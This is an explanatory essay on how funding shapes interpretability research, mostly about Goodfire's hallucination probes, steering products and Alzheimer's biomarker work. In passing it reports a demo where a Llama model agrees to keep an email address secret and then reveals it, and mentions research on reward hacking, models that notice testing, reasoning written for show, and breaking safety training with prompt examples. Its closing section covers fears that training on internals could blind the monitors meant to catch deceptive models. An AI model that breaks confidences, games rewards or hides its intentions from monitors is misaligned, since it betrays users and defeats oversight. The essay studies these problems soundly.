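# How commercial incentives shape which interpretability questions get studied

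## What interpretability research asks, and who pays for it

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It is needed because engineers design the training process but do not choose the billions of numbers that process sets inside the model, so a company can own a model that writes working code without knowing how the model does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the model's computations.

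Most interpretability research happens in companies that sell interpretability, in teams inside the companies that build AI models, and in university groups. These groups have different funders, who reward different results, and this probably affects which questions they study. The effect is hard to show because a question that attracts money can also be the sensible one to study next.

### What researchers look at

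A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer, then predicts the next token. These numbers are the model's activations, and the units that produce them are its neurons.

In image models, researchers could sometimes work out what a single neuron responds to. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI developer Anthropic, describes a neuron that responded to cars and drew on other neurons that responded to wheels. Most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. So researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something a person can name.

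A probe is the simplest tool for this. Researchers collect labeled examples, such as true and invented answers, record the activations for each, and fit a small classifier that predicts the label. A basic probe computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at one token, w and b are the fitted weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. Running the probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed h. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to label, and that it detects correlations, so a property may show up in the activations even if the model doesn't use it.

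A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained without labels, that approximates a model's activations h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the weights f are zero for any one input. It is trained to reconstruct h accurately with few directions. Researchers then look at which inputs give a direction a nonzero weight, and name the direction accordingly. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million such directions, called features, in one of its commercial models, and Amodei suspects that even a small model holds a billion concepts or more. The reconstruction loses some information. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues report, researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions, and the model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing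 power.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. The usual method adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Anthropic's best-known demonstration amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Four kinds of question

Sharkey and colleagues list the field's goals as monitoring AI systems, modifying them, predicting their behaviour, improving them and extracting knowledge from them. Sorting the field's questions by what would count as an answer helps to trace the influence of money.

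Control research tests whether people can change a model's behaviour, and its result is a model that behaves differently. Verification research tests whether an explanation or a detector is correct and what it misses, and its result is an error rate or a failed prediction. Discovery research looks for things a model has learned that people do not know. For example, researchers have extracted chess concepts from the game-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Basic research studies how a computation works, whether or not anybody has a use for the answer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), an example of basic research, reports neurons in the model Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one named person or place. Suppressing one of these neurons stops the model from recalling facts about that entity without affecting its recall of facts about others, though the effect was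 weaker in the other models tested.

Success on one kind of question does not guarantee success on another. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) describes an attempt to control models using a probe that detects false statements. Steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the errors in any of the seven models.

### Who pays

Investors and customers pay companies that sell interpretability, such as Goodfire, and reward results that visibly improve a model or give a client useful information. AI developers pay their own teams from the budget that also funds model development, and reward work that makes a product safer or cheaper to run, or that informs a decision about releasing it. Public agencies and foundations pay university groups. These groups are rewarded mostly for publishing, which favours new findings that other researchers can check.

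Academic, philanthropic and commercial interpretability research overlap. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did the work for *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* partly at ETH Zürich and partly through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund, Anthropic's fellowship programme and a grant through the funding platform Manifund paid for it. Goodfire later used their data. Anthropic also invests in interpretability start-ups, according to Amodei.

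Auditors, who check other people's claims, work across these settings. An auditor can be a specialist firm, a hospital research team or two people working independently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them.

### One problem, four questions

Language models sometimes invent facts, such as dates, citations or court cases. Researchers call these inventions hallucinations. They matter to everyone who builds or uses a model, so they are a good test of how the research setting shapes the questions researchers ask.

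A vendor asks how far it can cut the rate of invented claims, and *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) gives Goodfire's answer. One probe finds checkable claims in the text, and another estimates whether each is invented. When the estimate is high, the system separately prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim, and further probes grade the reply. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The paper reports two results that a customer can appreciate without knowing what a feature is. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight model (one anybody can download and examine), the method made invented claims 58% less likely, with the monitoring probes running and the best of 32 attempts chosen for each repair. Grading with probes cost about $3,818 over the first 300 training steps, against an estimated $344,064 for grading with a large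 model that has web search.

A developer urgently needs to know whether a probe that takes little compute can flag an invented fact in production, while the model is still writing. Obeso and colleagues came close to building such a probe. They used a language model with web search to label the names, dates and citations in long answers as supported or not, then fitted probes to those labels. Their best probe scored 0.90 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen invented item above a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1.0 is perfect. A well-known method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ scored 0.71. This was a clear research success, but the probe caught only about 70% of invented items while wrongly flagging 10% of sound ones, and the team judged it too unreliable for production. When they made the model decline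 to answer whenever the probe fired, achieving a worthwhile drop in invented answers also meant losing roughly half of the correct ones.

Developers' own papers show the standard such a probe would have to meet, although they deal with cyber misuse, not invented facts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that informed probes now running in Gemini. Their selected probe performed better than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and they weighted false alarms most heavily when setting its threshold. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for the developer Reflection AI. They set it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions because, they write, a monitor that blocks too many conversations makes the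 service unusable. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and, with an extra processor to run it, slowed the system's output by 0.6%. Software is another constraint, according to Khatri (2026), who writes in *Undercurrent*, a paper from the company Wrynx, that existing tools for reading activations suit offline research and do not run inside the systems that serve live traffic.

A university group can ignore these commercial concerns and study what mechanism makes models invent answers, even if nobody could sell the findings as they stand. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University repeatedly asked six open-weight models trivia questions, measured how much each neuron contributed to true and false answers, and fitted a classifier with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. It kept fewer than one neuron in a thousand. In Gemma-3-27B, a classifier using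 the remaining neurons distinguished true from invented trivia answers with 83.6% accuracy, against 65.2% for an equal number of random neurons. When the team scaled the neurons' activations up and down, stronger activations made the models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers under challenge and follow harmful instructions. The team therefore interpreted the neurons as reflecting a general tendency to comply. The same neurons also predicted invented answers in the base models, which suggests that they form before a company trains the model to act as an assistant.

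An auditor wants to know how often the monitor misses invented claims. Prasad and colleagues report later in their paper that Goodfire's monitor caught 56% of those the trained model made. Of the claims it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so roughly a third of all invented claims were properly repaired. Of the 58 points in the headline figure, 35 came from placing corrections in the running text, after which the model invented less in the rest of its answer. An auditor would also notice that the same pipeline labelled the training data and graded the final results, although the team checked samples by hand.

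Outside researchers have checked the Tsinghua result. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors in one subject area and tested them in others, such as law, finance and code. AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Their comparison is somewhat harsh because it counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged tone in a financial sentence, so part of the fall may come from changing the task. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, kept to factual questions and found that detection replicated and kept some of its power across datasets. But they also found that the method does not identify a unique set of hallucination neurons. Of the 22 neurons it selected, 19 had close substitutes it had passed over, and repeating the selection on resampled data gave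 noticeably different sets.

Checks like these need suitable test data and access to the model. *PARALLAX* (2026) criticises a popular benchmark that places correct and invented answers in the same prompt, which lets a detector succeed on wording alone. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reading internal states suits in-house teams better than outside validators, who often lack access to the model. The Goodfire and Tsinghua experiments used open-weight models, which removes that obstacle. Only Google and those it grants access can read Gemini's activations.

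### How to tell whether money changed the question

These groups all fitted classifiers to activations, but they studied different questions in different settings. This does not yet show that money redirected anyone's research, because an ordinary division of labour could have produced the same differences. Money redirects research when the same people would otherwise have studied something else, and nobody can directly observe what they would have studied.

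Timing is the best evidence of commercial influence on research questions. If a team changes its question soon after its funding or its employer's needs change, and no new result explains the move, commercial pressure is a plausible cause. The order of events therefore matters a good deal in explaining why Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed direction in 2025. Comparing groups that have similar skills and access to models but different funders also helps. If a team drops a question and others then make progress on it, that is some evidence too, because the question could still produce results. The choice of headline is weaker evidence. Goodfire's researchers led with the 58% figure but also measured and published the 56% figure, so any commercial influence there affected what they emphasized.

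Unpublished company research complicates all of this, because questions studied in private leave no public record to compare. Sharkey and colleagues credit industry with much of the field's progress, but add that corporations publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest.

Whenever commercial incentives seem to explain why a question was studied, three other explanations need testing. The first is that the question may have been easier, in which case groups with every kind of funding should favour it. Sharkey and colleagues describe "streetlight interpretability", the habit of choosing tasks because they are simple to define and study. Ease would also explain a shortage of verification, whatever the commercial incentives, because good checks take a lot of work. When Obeso and colleagues tested their automatic labelling system by planting known errors in text, it found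 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the untouched items, so a trustworthy miss rate would require better labels.

Researchers' own preferences may explain which questions they study. If so, they should keep working on the same questions when they change jobs, and their earlier papers should predict their later work. Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, pursued much the same programme at Google, then at OpenAI, then at Anthropic, which he helped to found. Since all three employers funded it, it is unlikely that any one of them dictated it, though their money may well have determined how many people joined him.

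Interpretability research may also have shifted towards controlling models because safety seemed to require it. In that case, the shift should follow a new risk or a new argument about risk, and researchers should report unflattering measurements as well as impressive ones. Sharkey and colleagues argue that interpretability has a comparative advantage in auditing, debugging and monitoring, because most of machine learning already works on controlling behaviour. If they are right, safety alone is a poor explanation for the shift, though a team that expects steering to make models safer could reasonably disagree.

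Stated motives will rarely show whether safety or commercial interest drives a piece of research. Amodei argues that interpretability is in a race with the growing power of AI models, and in the same essay he announces that Anthropic will apply it commercially to gain "a unique advantage", especially in industries that value explanations. He can mean both, but the two motives conflict over narrower choices, such as how many harmful requests a monitor may let through to avoid false alarms for paying customers.

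## How companies that sell interpretability choose problems

Goodfire is the best case for studying how commercial incentives shape research questions, because the San Francisco start-up has raised about $207 million since 2024 and its staff have described how they pick projects. Myra Deng, its head of product, explained the process in February 2026 on the Latent Space podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. Goodfire's staff ask customers and researchers at other labs what isn't working in machine learning. They try existing interpretability methods on those problems, see where the methods fail, and turn the failures into research projects. The chief scientist, Tom McGrath, also spends a lot of his time talking to customers.

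By Goodfire's own account, customers influence its research from the first step. Whether that narrows the research depends on who the customers are and what they can buy, and both have changed since the company started.

### What investors paid for

Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, traces Goodfire's thinking to a post that Eric Ho, now its chief executive, published in December 2023. Ho argued that for-profit companies could grow much faster than non-profits, and that start-ups working on short-term safety problems would later be well placed to work on long-term risks. McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 wanting to make interpretability "useful". He and Ho founded Goodfire that June with Dan Balsam, an engineer from Ho's previous company. They favoured applied work before they had any investors, so investor pressure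 can't fully explain that preference.

Goodfire raised a $7 million seed round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners in August 2024. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures and joined by Anthropic, at a valuation that Contrary Research puts at $200 million. A third round of $150 million, led by B Capital in February 2026, valued the company at $1.25 billion. OpenAI has since explored buying an interpretability startup for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

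The promises to investors were mostly about control. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures says in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that the team is helping businesses "truly understand, guide, and control their AI systems". Goodfire commits the money to research and to developing its platform, Ember, with customers. Ho was more ambitious on *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, where he predicted that the field would "figure it all out" in 2028.

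In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, published in July 2025, Ho put alignment and auditing first among the possible uses of interpretability, including tests for problems such as flattery and scheming. Debugging, editing and scientific discovery came after. Seven months later, when Goodfire announced its third funding round in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, it named intentional design and scientific discovery as the two main uses for its platform. Intentional design is Goodfire's name for using interpretability to control what a model learns in training, and the company placed monitoring under the same heading. Auditing no longer had its own heading. An essay and a funding announcement have different purposes, so this is weak evidence that the research changed, but it does suggest which uses Goodfire expected people to pay for.

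### From a steering interface to contracts

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as the first hosted programming interface for mechanistic interpretability. Users sent text to one of two of Meta's open-weight Llama models and could search for SAE features, read them, and turn them up or down. Early users included the Japanese online retailer Rakuten, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make models fail. Goodfire suggested using Ember to strengthen a model's refusals against attempts to get round its safety training, or to build simple classifiers. One of its examples used three features to judge the sentiment of financial text and got 75% of cases right.

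AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference demonstration shows the appeal of using interpretability to debug models. Mark Bissell of Goodfire gave a Llama model his email address and told it never to reveal it. The model replied that it would comply, but gave the address as soon as he asked. Goodfire's Ember tool let him select a word in the reply and examine the features active at that point. The demonstration showed that a user could inspect and change one particular failure, but not that doing so would prevent the next one.

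Before launching Ember, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. Safety researchers could apply for access to them. This was a reasonable precaution for a public product, but it meant that outsiders needed the company's permission to study harmful behaviour with Ember.

Goodfire charged for Ember by the token. Contrary Research gives prices of $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer running the larger model at that limit continuously for a year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire may have agreed higher limits with big customers, but it would have needed a very large number of ordinary customers to justify a valuation of $1.25 billion.

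Deng says that steering through the first interface worked less well than prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), both of which customers already had. Goodfire also found that probes reading raw activations were often better at detecting invented facts, harmful intent or personal information than probes reading SAE features.

In February 2026, the same month it announced the third funding round, Goodfire deprecated the interface and its SAE demo, according to AI Engineer. Goodfire had been calling Ember a general-purpose platform since April 2025, so the name already covered more than steering, and much of the technology behind the public interface probably remained in use. A July 2026 directory entry, API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, describes the company as consolidating its interpretability work into a newer product called Silico.

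After Ember and before Silico, Goodfire had a platform it called a "model design environment". Its researchers worked there alongside customers and used it to study models, improve their behaviour and monitor them in use. Goodfire said it was taking on "a few select design partners". By May 2026 it was offering Silico, and companies had to request access. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes Silico as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Under Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use*, an order can include engineering support, research and agreed deliverables as well as software. In August 2026 the research firm Verdantix listed a download for individual researchers using Macs, alongside an enterprise version and some consulting, so a researcher without a large contract could again use at least part of the technology.

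The commercial and scientific reasons for dropping Ember's public interface are hard to separate. Steering did not work well enough, which is a scientific result. But prompting is the right baseline only for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. A researcher who wants to know what a feature does can learn something from steering even when a prompt would produce the same behaviour more reliably. Contrary Research reported in 2025 that hundreds of researchers were using Ember for fundamental work and that its traffic was nearly tripling every month. Goodfire closed it anyway, most likely because it was not a good enough product. Researchers with their own hardware could still use the SAEs for both Llama models, which Goodfire released openly in January 2025.

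### What fits in a contract

Rakuten's contract shows what customers need once a demonstration is over. The retailer wanted to find personal information in users' queries to avoid passing it on to outside providers. It needed to know which words to remove, so a classifier that flagged whole sentences was no use. The system had to work in English and Japanese, and the way the model splits Japanese text into tokens caused many bugs. Because privacy ruled out training on real customers' data, Goodfire trained its detectors on synthetic examples and could use real queries only to test them.

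These constraints led to a finding that researchers might have missed in a tidier experiment. SAE features worked well for Rakuten, and Deng thinks this was because the training data was noisy. When Goodfire had good data, plain probes usually worked better. This supports the company's argument that customers' problems are scientifically useful, since other researchers can now test whether SAE features do better when training data is noisy.

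A job like this also has to suit the customer. Rakuten could say in advance what it wanted to find and measure how often the detector was wrong, and the detector was cheap enough to run on every query. An open-ended question, such as whether a model has learned a harmful tendency that nobody has thought of, is much harder to specify in a contract because neither side can say when the work is finished.

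Goodfire needs access to a model's activations, and it invites enquiries from companies that train or fine-tune their own models. A hospital or bank that rents a closed model can't buy this kind of service unless the model's developer cooperates.

Goodfire uses concrete results to attract customers. Its page *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises a method about 90 times cheaper per intervention than using a language model as a judge, which matches the ratio between the two grading costs in *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's hallucination paper. The page also reports about 30% more viable candidate materials from a model that received feedback from its own internals. For the Mayo Clinic, the company used a genomics model to predict which genetic variants cause disease and produced an open database covering 4.2 million of them.

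Interpretability companies have a good scientific reason to work with biology customers, as well as a commercial one. Ho argues that models of the physical world make better test cases than language models because researchers can check a feature against measurements. When Goodfire examined Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, it could compare the model's features with genes and other structures that biologists had already labelled. Nobody has an equivalent list of the concepts a language model should contain.

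### The Alzheimer's study

Goodfire's strongest claim for commercial interpretability comes from its work with Prima Mente, a healthcare AI start-up and one of its first customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). Prima Mente had a model that could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, but the company didn't know which signals the model used. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that Prima Mente needed a much shorter list of candidate biomarkers to test specific ones and move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

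The model, Pleiades, has seven billion parameters. Prima Mente trained it on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the pattern of chemical tags that helps control which genes are active. Some of the data came from cell-free DNA, short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. A separate classifier combined Pleiades' representations of a person's fragments into one prediction. Its training data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

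In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), Goodfire reports that probes on the model's last layer could accurately read both the methylation and the length of a fragment. To see whether the classifier relied on either, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. They then found the features that mattered most by using gradients, which estimate how much the output would shift if a feature changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

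They then tested fragment length without the large model. They took seven measurements of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors for only 81 people. Some of that many candidates will look useful by luck, so the researchers repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the training data and kept the 11 predictors selected at least 90% of the time. A simple classifier with those 11 scored an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study called OPTIMA. The same procedure scored 0.55 with methylation and 0.54 with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. All three together scored 0.84.

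These results are encouraging, but the test included only 25 people, which is very few. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, so the true performance could be barely better than guessing or close to perfect. The interval for methylation, 0.29 to 0.79, overlaps much of that range. Fragment length may generalise better than methylation, but the study is too small to establish this.

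Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, and the company interpreted this to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That is possible, but a classifier that failed to work on samples from another study would also score about 0.5.

The researchers acknowledge that fragment length could reflect the disease or an artefact of how the data was collected, and that finding out requires experiments outside the scope of the study. They call the work "an early proof-of-concept" and say its contribution is to help scientists decide which hypotheses to test first.

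Eight days later, Goodfire called the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that can be adapted to many tasks) in its funding announcement. Goodfire's *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built* still used the phrase in July 2026. The study does not support it. Goodfire identified what a model was relying on and used that to form a promising hypothesis about Alzheimer's. It would become a major finding if fragment length predicted the disease in several larger groups, with blood collected and processed in different ways.

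The finding is also less novel than the announcement implies. Alzheimer's News Today's *Measuring DNA from dead nerve cells may help diagnose Alzheimer's* reports that scientists had already studied this DNA as the basis for a blood test. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, though Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's. A biologist who knew the cancer work might have tried it anyway, and the study has no comparison that shows how much time the interpretability work saved.

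Commercial pressure probably influenced this project less than it might seem. McGrath had co-authored the earlier work that extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, so he was interested in learning from models before he had anything to sell. The customer's influence is clearer in the choice of Alzheimer's and in where the work stopped, which was at the shortlist Prima Mente needed. Testing that shortlist takes more patients and time. In January Goodfire said validation in larger groups was under way, and the biotechnology publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is running studies that follow people over time.

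### Other vendors

Goodfire's competitors sell to different customers and so face different problems. Contrary Research reported in August 2025 that Tilde had raised $8 million and had released a tool for controlling models with SAEs a week before Ember came out. Tilde then shifted towards infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train. For Tilde, the cost of collecting activations is a research problem in itself, separate from interpreting them.

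Reticular works on protein models, including the one behind a widely used structure predictor. It has shown that adjusting a model's features can change a predicted property, such as how much of a protein is exposed to water, without changing the input sequence. Wisent, a much smaller company, sells filters that customers can tune on little data and start using within minutes. Contrary Research notes that Wisent gives up depth of explanation for this speed. Customers who want a working filter quickly are unlikely to pay for lengthy research into why it works.

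Guide Labs builds models that are interpretable by design, and its product is called Clarity. Designing the model changes the research question, because the company doesn't have to reverse-engineer someone else's model but does have to persuade customers that they won't lose much performance by choosing an interpretable one. Investors are still funding interpretability companies, including Resect AI, which raised $25 million in September 2026.

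Tilde, Reticular and Wisent all offer ways to change a model, as Goodfire's Ember did. Contrary Research picked them as Goodfire's rivals, so the selection would naturally leave out firms that only check other people's explanations. Still, the similarity is hard to attribute to investors' instructions, since the companies have quite different funding and customers. They may all offer control over models simply because it is the easiest thing to sell.

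### Does revenue narrow the research?

The argument that customers influence which problems these companies study is fairly simple. Customers pay for work on problems they have noticed, in models whose internals the vendor can access, and they want results they can measure before the contract ends. If customers' problems determine the research, other questions should gradually get less attention. These include questions that take a long time to answer, such as how a model comes to represent something during training, and unwelcome questions, such as whether an explanation that a customer has already accepted is wrong.

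Goodfire replies that working on real problems improves the science. In its February 2026 announcement, the company says that work with customers gives it "empirical feedback", and that it keeps investing in basic research because the field would not exist without that research. The claim about feedback holds up well. Goodfire learned from customers' tasks that steering worked less well than prompting and that SAE features were often worse than raw activations. Both results counted against methods it was selling, and Deng discussed them openly on the day of the funding announcement.

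Ho also says that independence helps, because a team inside an AI developer mostly studies that developer's models, while Goodfire can compare language, image, video and genomics models from many partners. The range of Goodfire's published work supports this.

A rough test of the second half is to sort sixteen works that Goodfire released or featured between April 2025 and November 2026 by the question each one addresses. This sample over-represents whatever the company was promoting at a few particular times.

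Eight of the sixteen are basic research. Three came out within a week in November 2025, on memorisation, on the assumptions that interpretability methods make about language, and on the relationship between steering and prompting. The last of these, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gives a way to convert between the strength of a steering intervention and the number of examples in a prompt. Bissell says it can predict how many examples it would take to break a model's safety training. In another of the eight, *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, Goodfire found that the DNA model's activations encode a species' place on the evolutionary tree. Biologists already knew these relationships, so the discovery was about the model rather than biology. The others cover a reasoning model, why larger models learn more, and the role of individual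 neurons, which is the subject of Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and of *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026).

Three of Goodfire's papers are about control. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* presents a tool for editing images through a model's features. *Features as Rewards* is about hallucinations, and *Predictive Data Debugging* is about predicting and changing what a model will learn from its training data. The non-profit Ai2 describes a similar project, in which Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples and tested fixes. This was possible because Ai2's training process is open.

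Only the Alzheimer's study counts as discovery. The other four count as verification, broadly defined, because a paper about a detector has to measure how well it works. Three cover personal information at Rakuten, models that can tell when they are being tested, and models whose written reasoning is for show. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

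| Kind of question | April 2025 to January 2026 | February to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 5 | 3 |
| Control | 1 | 2 |
| Verification, including new detectors | 1 | 3 |
| Discovery | 1 | 0 |

Half of the sample is basic research, so the strong version of the narrowing argument, that revenue pushes out basic questions, is wrong about Goodfire's published work. The papers shift slightly towards control and detection after the third funding round, which fits the company's statement that it was starting to put more effort into training. But reclassifying two papers would erase most of the shift, and published papers are also weak evidence of how staff divide their time.

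Much of the basic research follows interests that the researchers already had. Nick Cammarata studied neurons and circuits with Chris Olah at OpenAI before he wrote about neurons at Goodfire. Lee Sharkey led early work on sparse autoencoders at Apollo Research and now leads a group that studies a model's weights directly. Goodfire hired well-known researchers, who were probably attracted in part by the freedom to continue their own work. If so, basic research also helps the company recruit, which gives it a commercial reason to keep funding that research.

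Investors probably provide most of the money for this basic research. Goodfire has raised some $200 million in under two years, while Ember's prices were low and the later platform began with only a few partners. The publication record therefore shows that a company with customers can keep doing basic research while investors are willing to fund it, but not that customers alone would pay for it.

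Customers may have more influence over which basic questions Goodfire studies than over whether it does basic research at all. Deng says that after steering fell short of prompting, Goodfire's steering specialists looked for research that would make steering more powerful. A paper on how steering and prompting are related is good basic research, and it also addresses a question that a company with a disappointing steering product would want answered. A university group might well have chosen the same question, though perhaps with less urgency.

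Customer feedback works best when customers can see the failure. Rakuten will notice if a filter removes the wrong words, and anyone can compare steering a model with prompting it. A customer is much less likely to notice that an explanation is plausible but wrong, especially if the model still performs well. None of the sixteen works is a follow-up test of the Alzheimer's biomarker or the hallucination monitor, the two results Goodfire featured most prominently when announcing its largest funding round. Ten months is short for a clinical follow-up but long enough to retest a monitor on an open-weight model.

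## The dispute over using interpretability to train models

On 5 February 2026, the day it announced its third funding round, Goodfire published McGrath's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. The essay argues that interpretability should be used to guide how models learn as well as to explain finished ones. AI safety researchers on the forum LessWrong objected almost at once, because they feared that training on a model's internals would ruin the tools they hope to use to catch dangerous models. The dispute is the clearest case in interpretability where a use that customers might pay for could damage a use needed for safety.

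### Shaping what a model learns

Developers usually train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. McGrath wants them to watch what the model is learning and correct it during training, an approach called intentional design. In the simplest version, a probe or feature scores the model's internal activity and training uses that score, for example by rewarding a correction that the probe rates as likely to be true.

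A more ambitious version would let developers choose what a model learns from each example. McGrath gives the example of a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire compares SAE features with the gradient, which indicates how a training step would change the model. The score for feature i is the average, over all tokens t, of fᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t)), where fᵢ(t) is the feature's activity, dᵢ is its direction and g(t) is the gradient at that token. The scores show which features the example affects most. A language model could then use the features' labels and a request to avoid pirate speech to decide which changes to keep.

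McGrath says that deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because the data still favours pirate talk, so the model learns it some other way. He calls this "fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. He proposes instead making the wanted behaviour easier to learn than the unwanted one. Goodfire's current techniques can do this only for relatively simple behaviours.

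McGrath also has a scientific reason for working on training. He finds most proposed benchmarks for interpretability unconvincing, and sees training as a direct test of whether the tools help produce the model people wanted. This is a good argument for studying control, and it suits a company whose customers can see the same result. But a tool can improve training even if the explanation that comes with it is wrong, so the explanation still has to be verified separately.

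### The experiment on invented facts

In Goodfire's first demonstration, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to invent fewer facts. They used about 20,000 questions requiring long factual answers, in fields such as biology and law, and kept 999 for testing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers and graded Gemma's attempts to repair the false ones. The team trained its probes to predict those labels, with separate probes for grading retractions and corrections.

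Each attempted repair received a reward r = l × s × p. The untrained Gemma scored the reply for legibility (l) and for staying on topic (s), and the relevant grading probe estimated whether the repair had worked (p). Because these scores were multiplied, a reply that scored near zero on any of them received almost no reward. The team also steered the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, because retracting a claim is easier to learn than correcting it.

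During training, the probes were applied to a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new model's text, not to the new model itself. The new model could therefore raise its score only by changing what it wrote. Training ran for 360 steps.

Goodfire said in its funding announcement that it cut hallucinations "by half using interpretability-informed training". This overstates the effect of training. Of the 58 percentage points in the headline figure, only 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less on its own, 13 came from successful repairs, and the other 35 came from leaving the corrections in the text. A developer who used the trained model without the monitoring probes would see a reduction of about 10%.

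The baselines show that training still helped. With the same monitor and with corrections placed in its text, the untrained Gemma invented roughly 30% less. Training, together with choosing the best of 32 attempts at each repair, nearly doubled that reduction. The team also picked the best of 256 repairs by the untrained model, using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades. The probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often, so Gemma's activations contained information about its mistakes that was missing from its written grades.

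The team then checked for side effects. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so training had not simply reduced the number of claims. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. The worst problem was that, in rare cases, repeated or severe corrections made the rest of an answer degenerate.

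The team tested whether the probes still worked on the model they had helped to train, which is the important check for the dispute with the safety researchers. When the team ran the grading probes on the trained model's own activations, about as many repairs succeeded as before. Prasad and colleagues call this "only a first data point", though an encouraging one. The result is also commercially useful, because it means a customer can run one model instead of two. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath adds that when Goodfire trained too hard, the model's writing became incoherent before the probes failed.

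Invented facts are an easy test case because Gemini could look up Gemma's claims without reading its activations. If the probes' scores had improved but Gemma had kept inventing as many facts, the team would probably have noticed. The critics worry most about deception, and nobody has an equivalent way to check whether a model is hiding its intentions.

### The critics' argument

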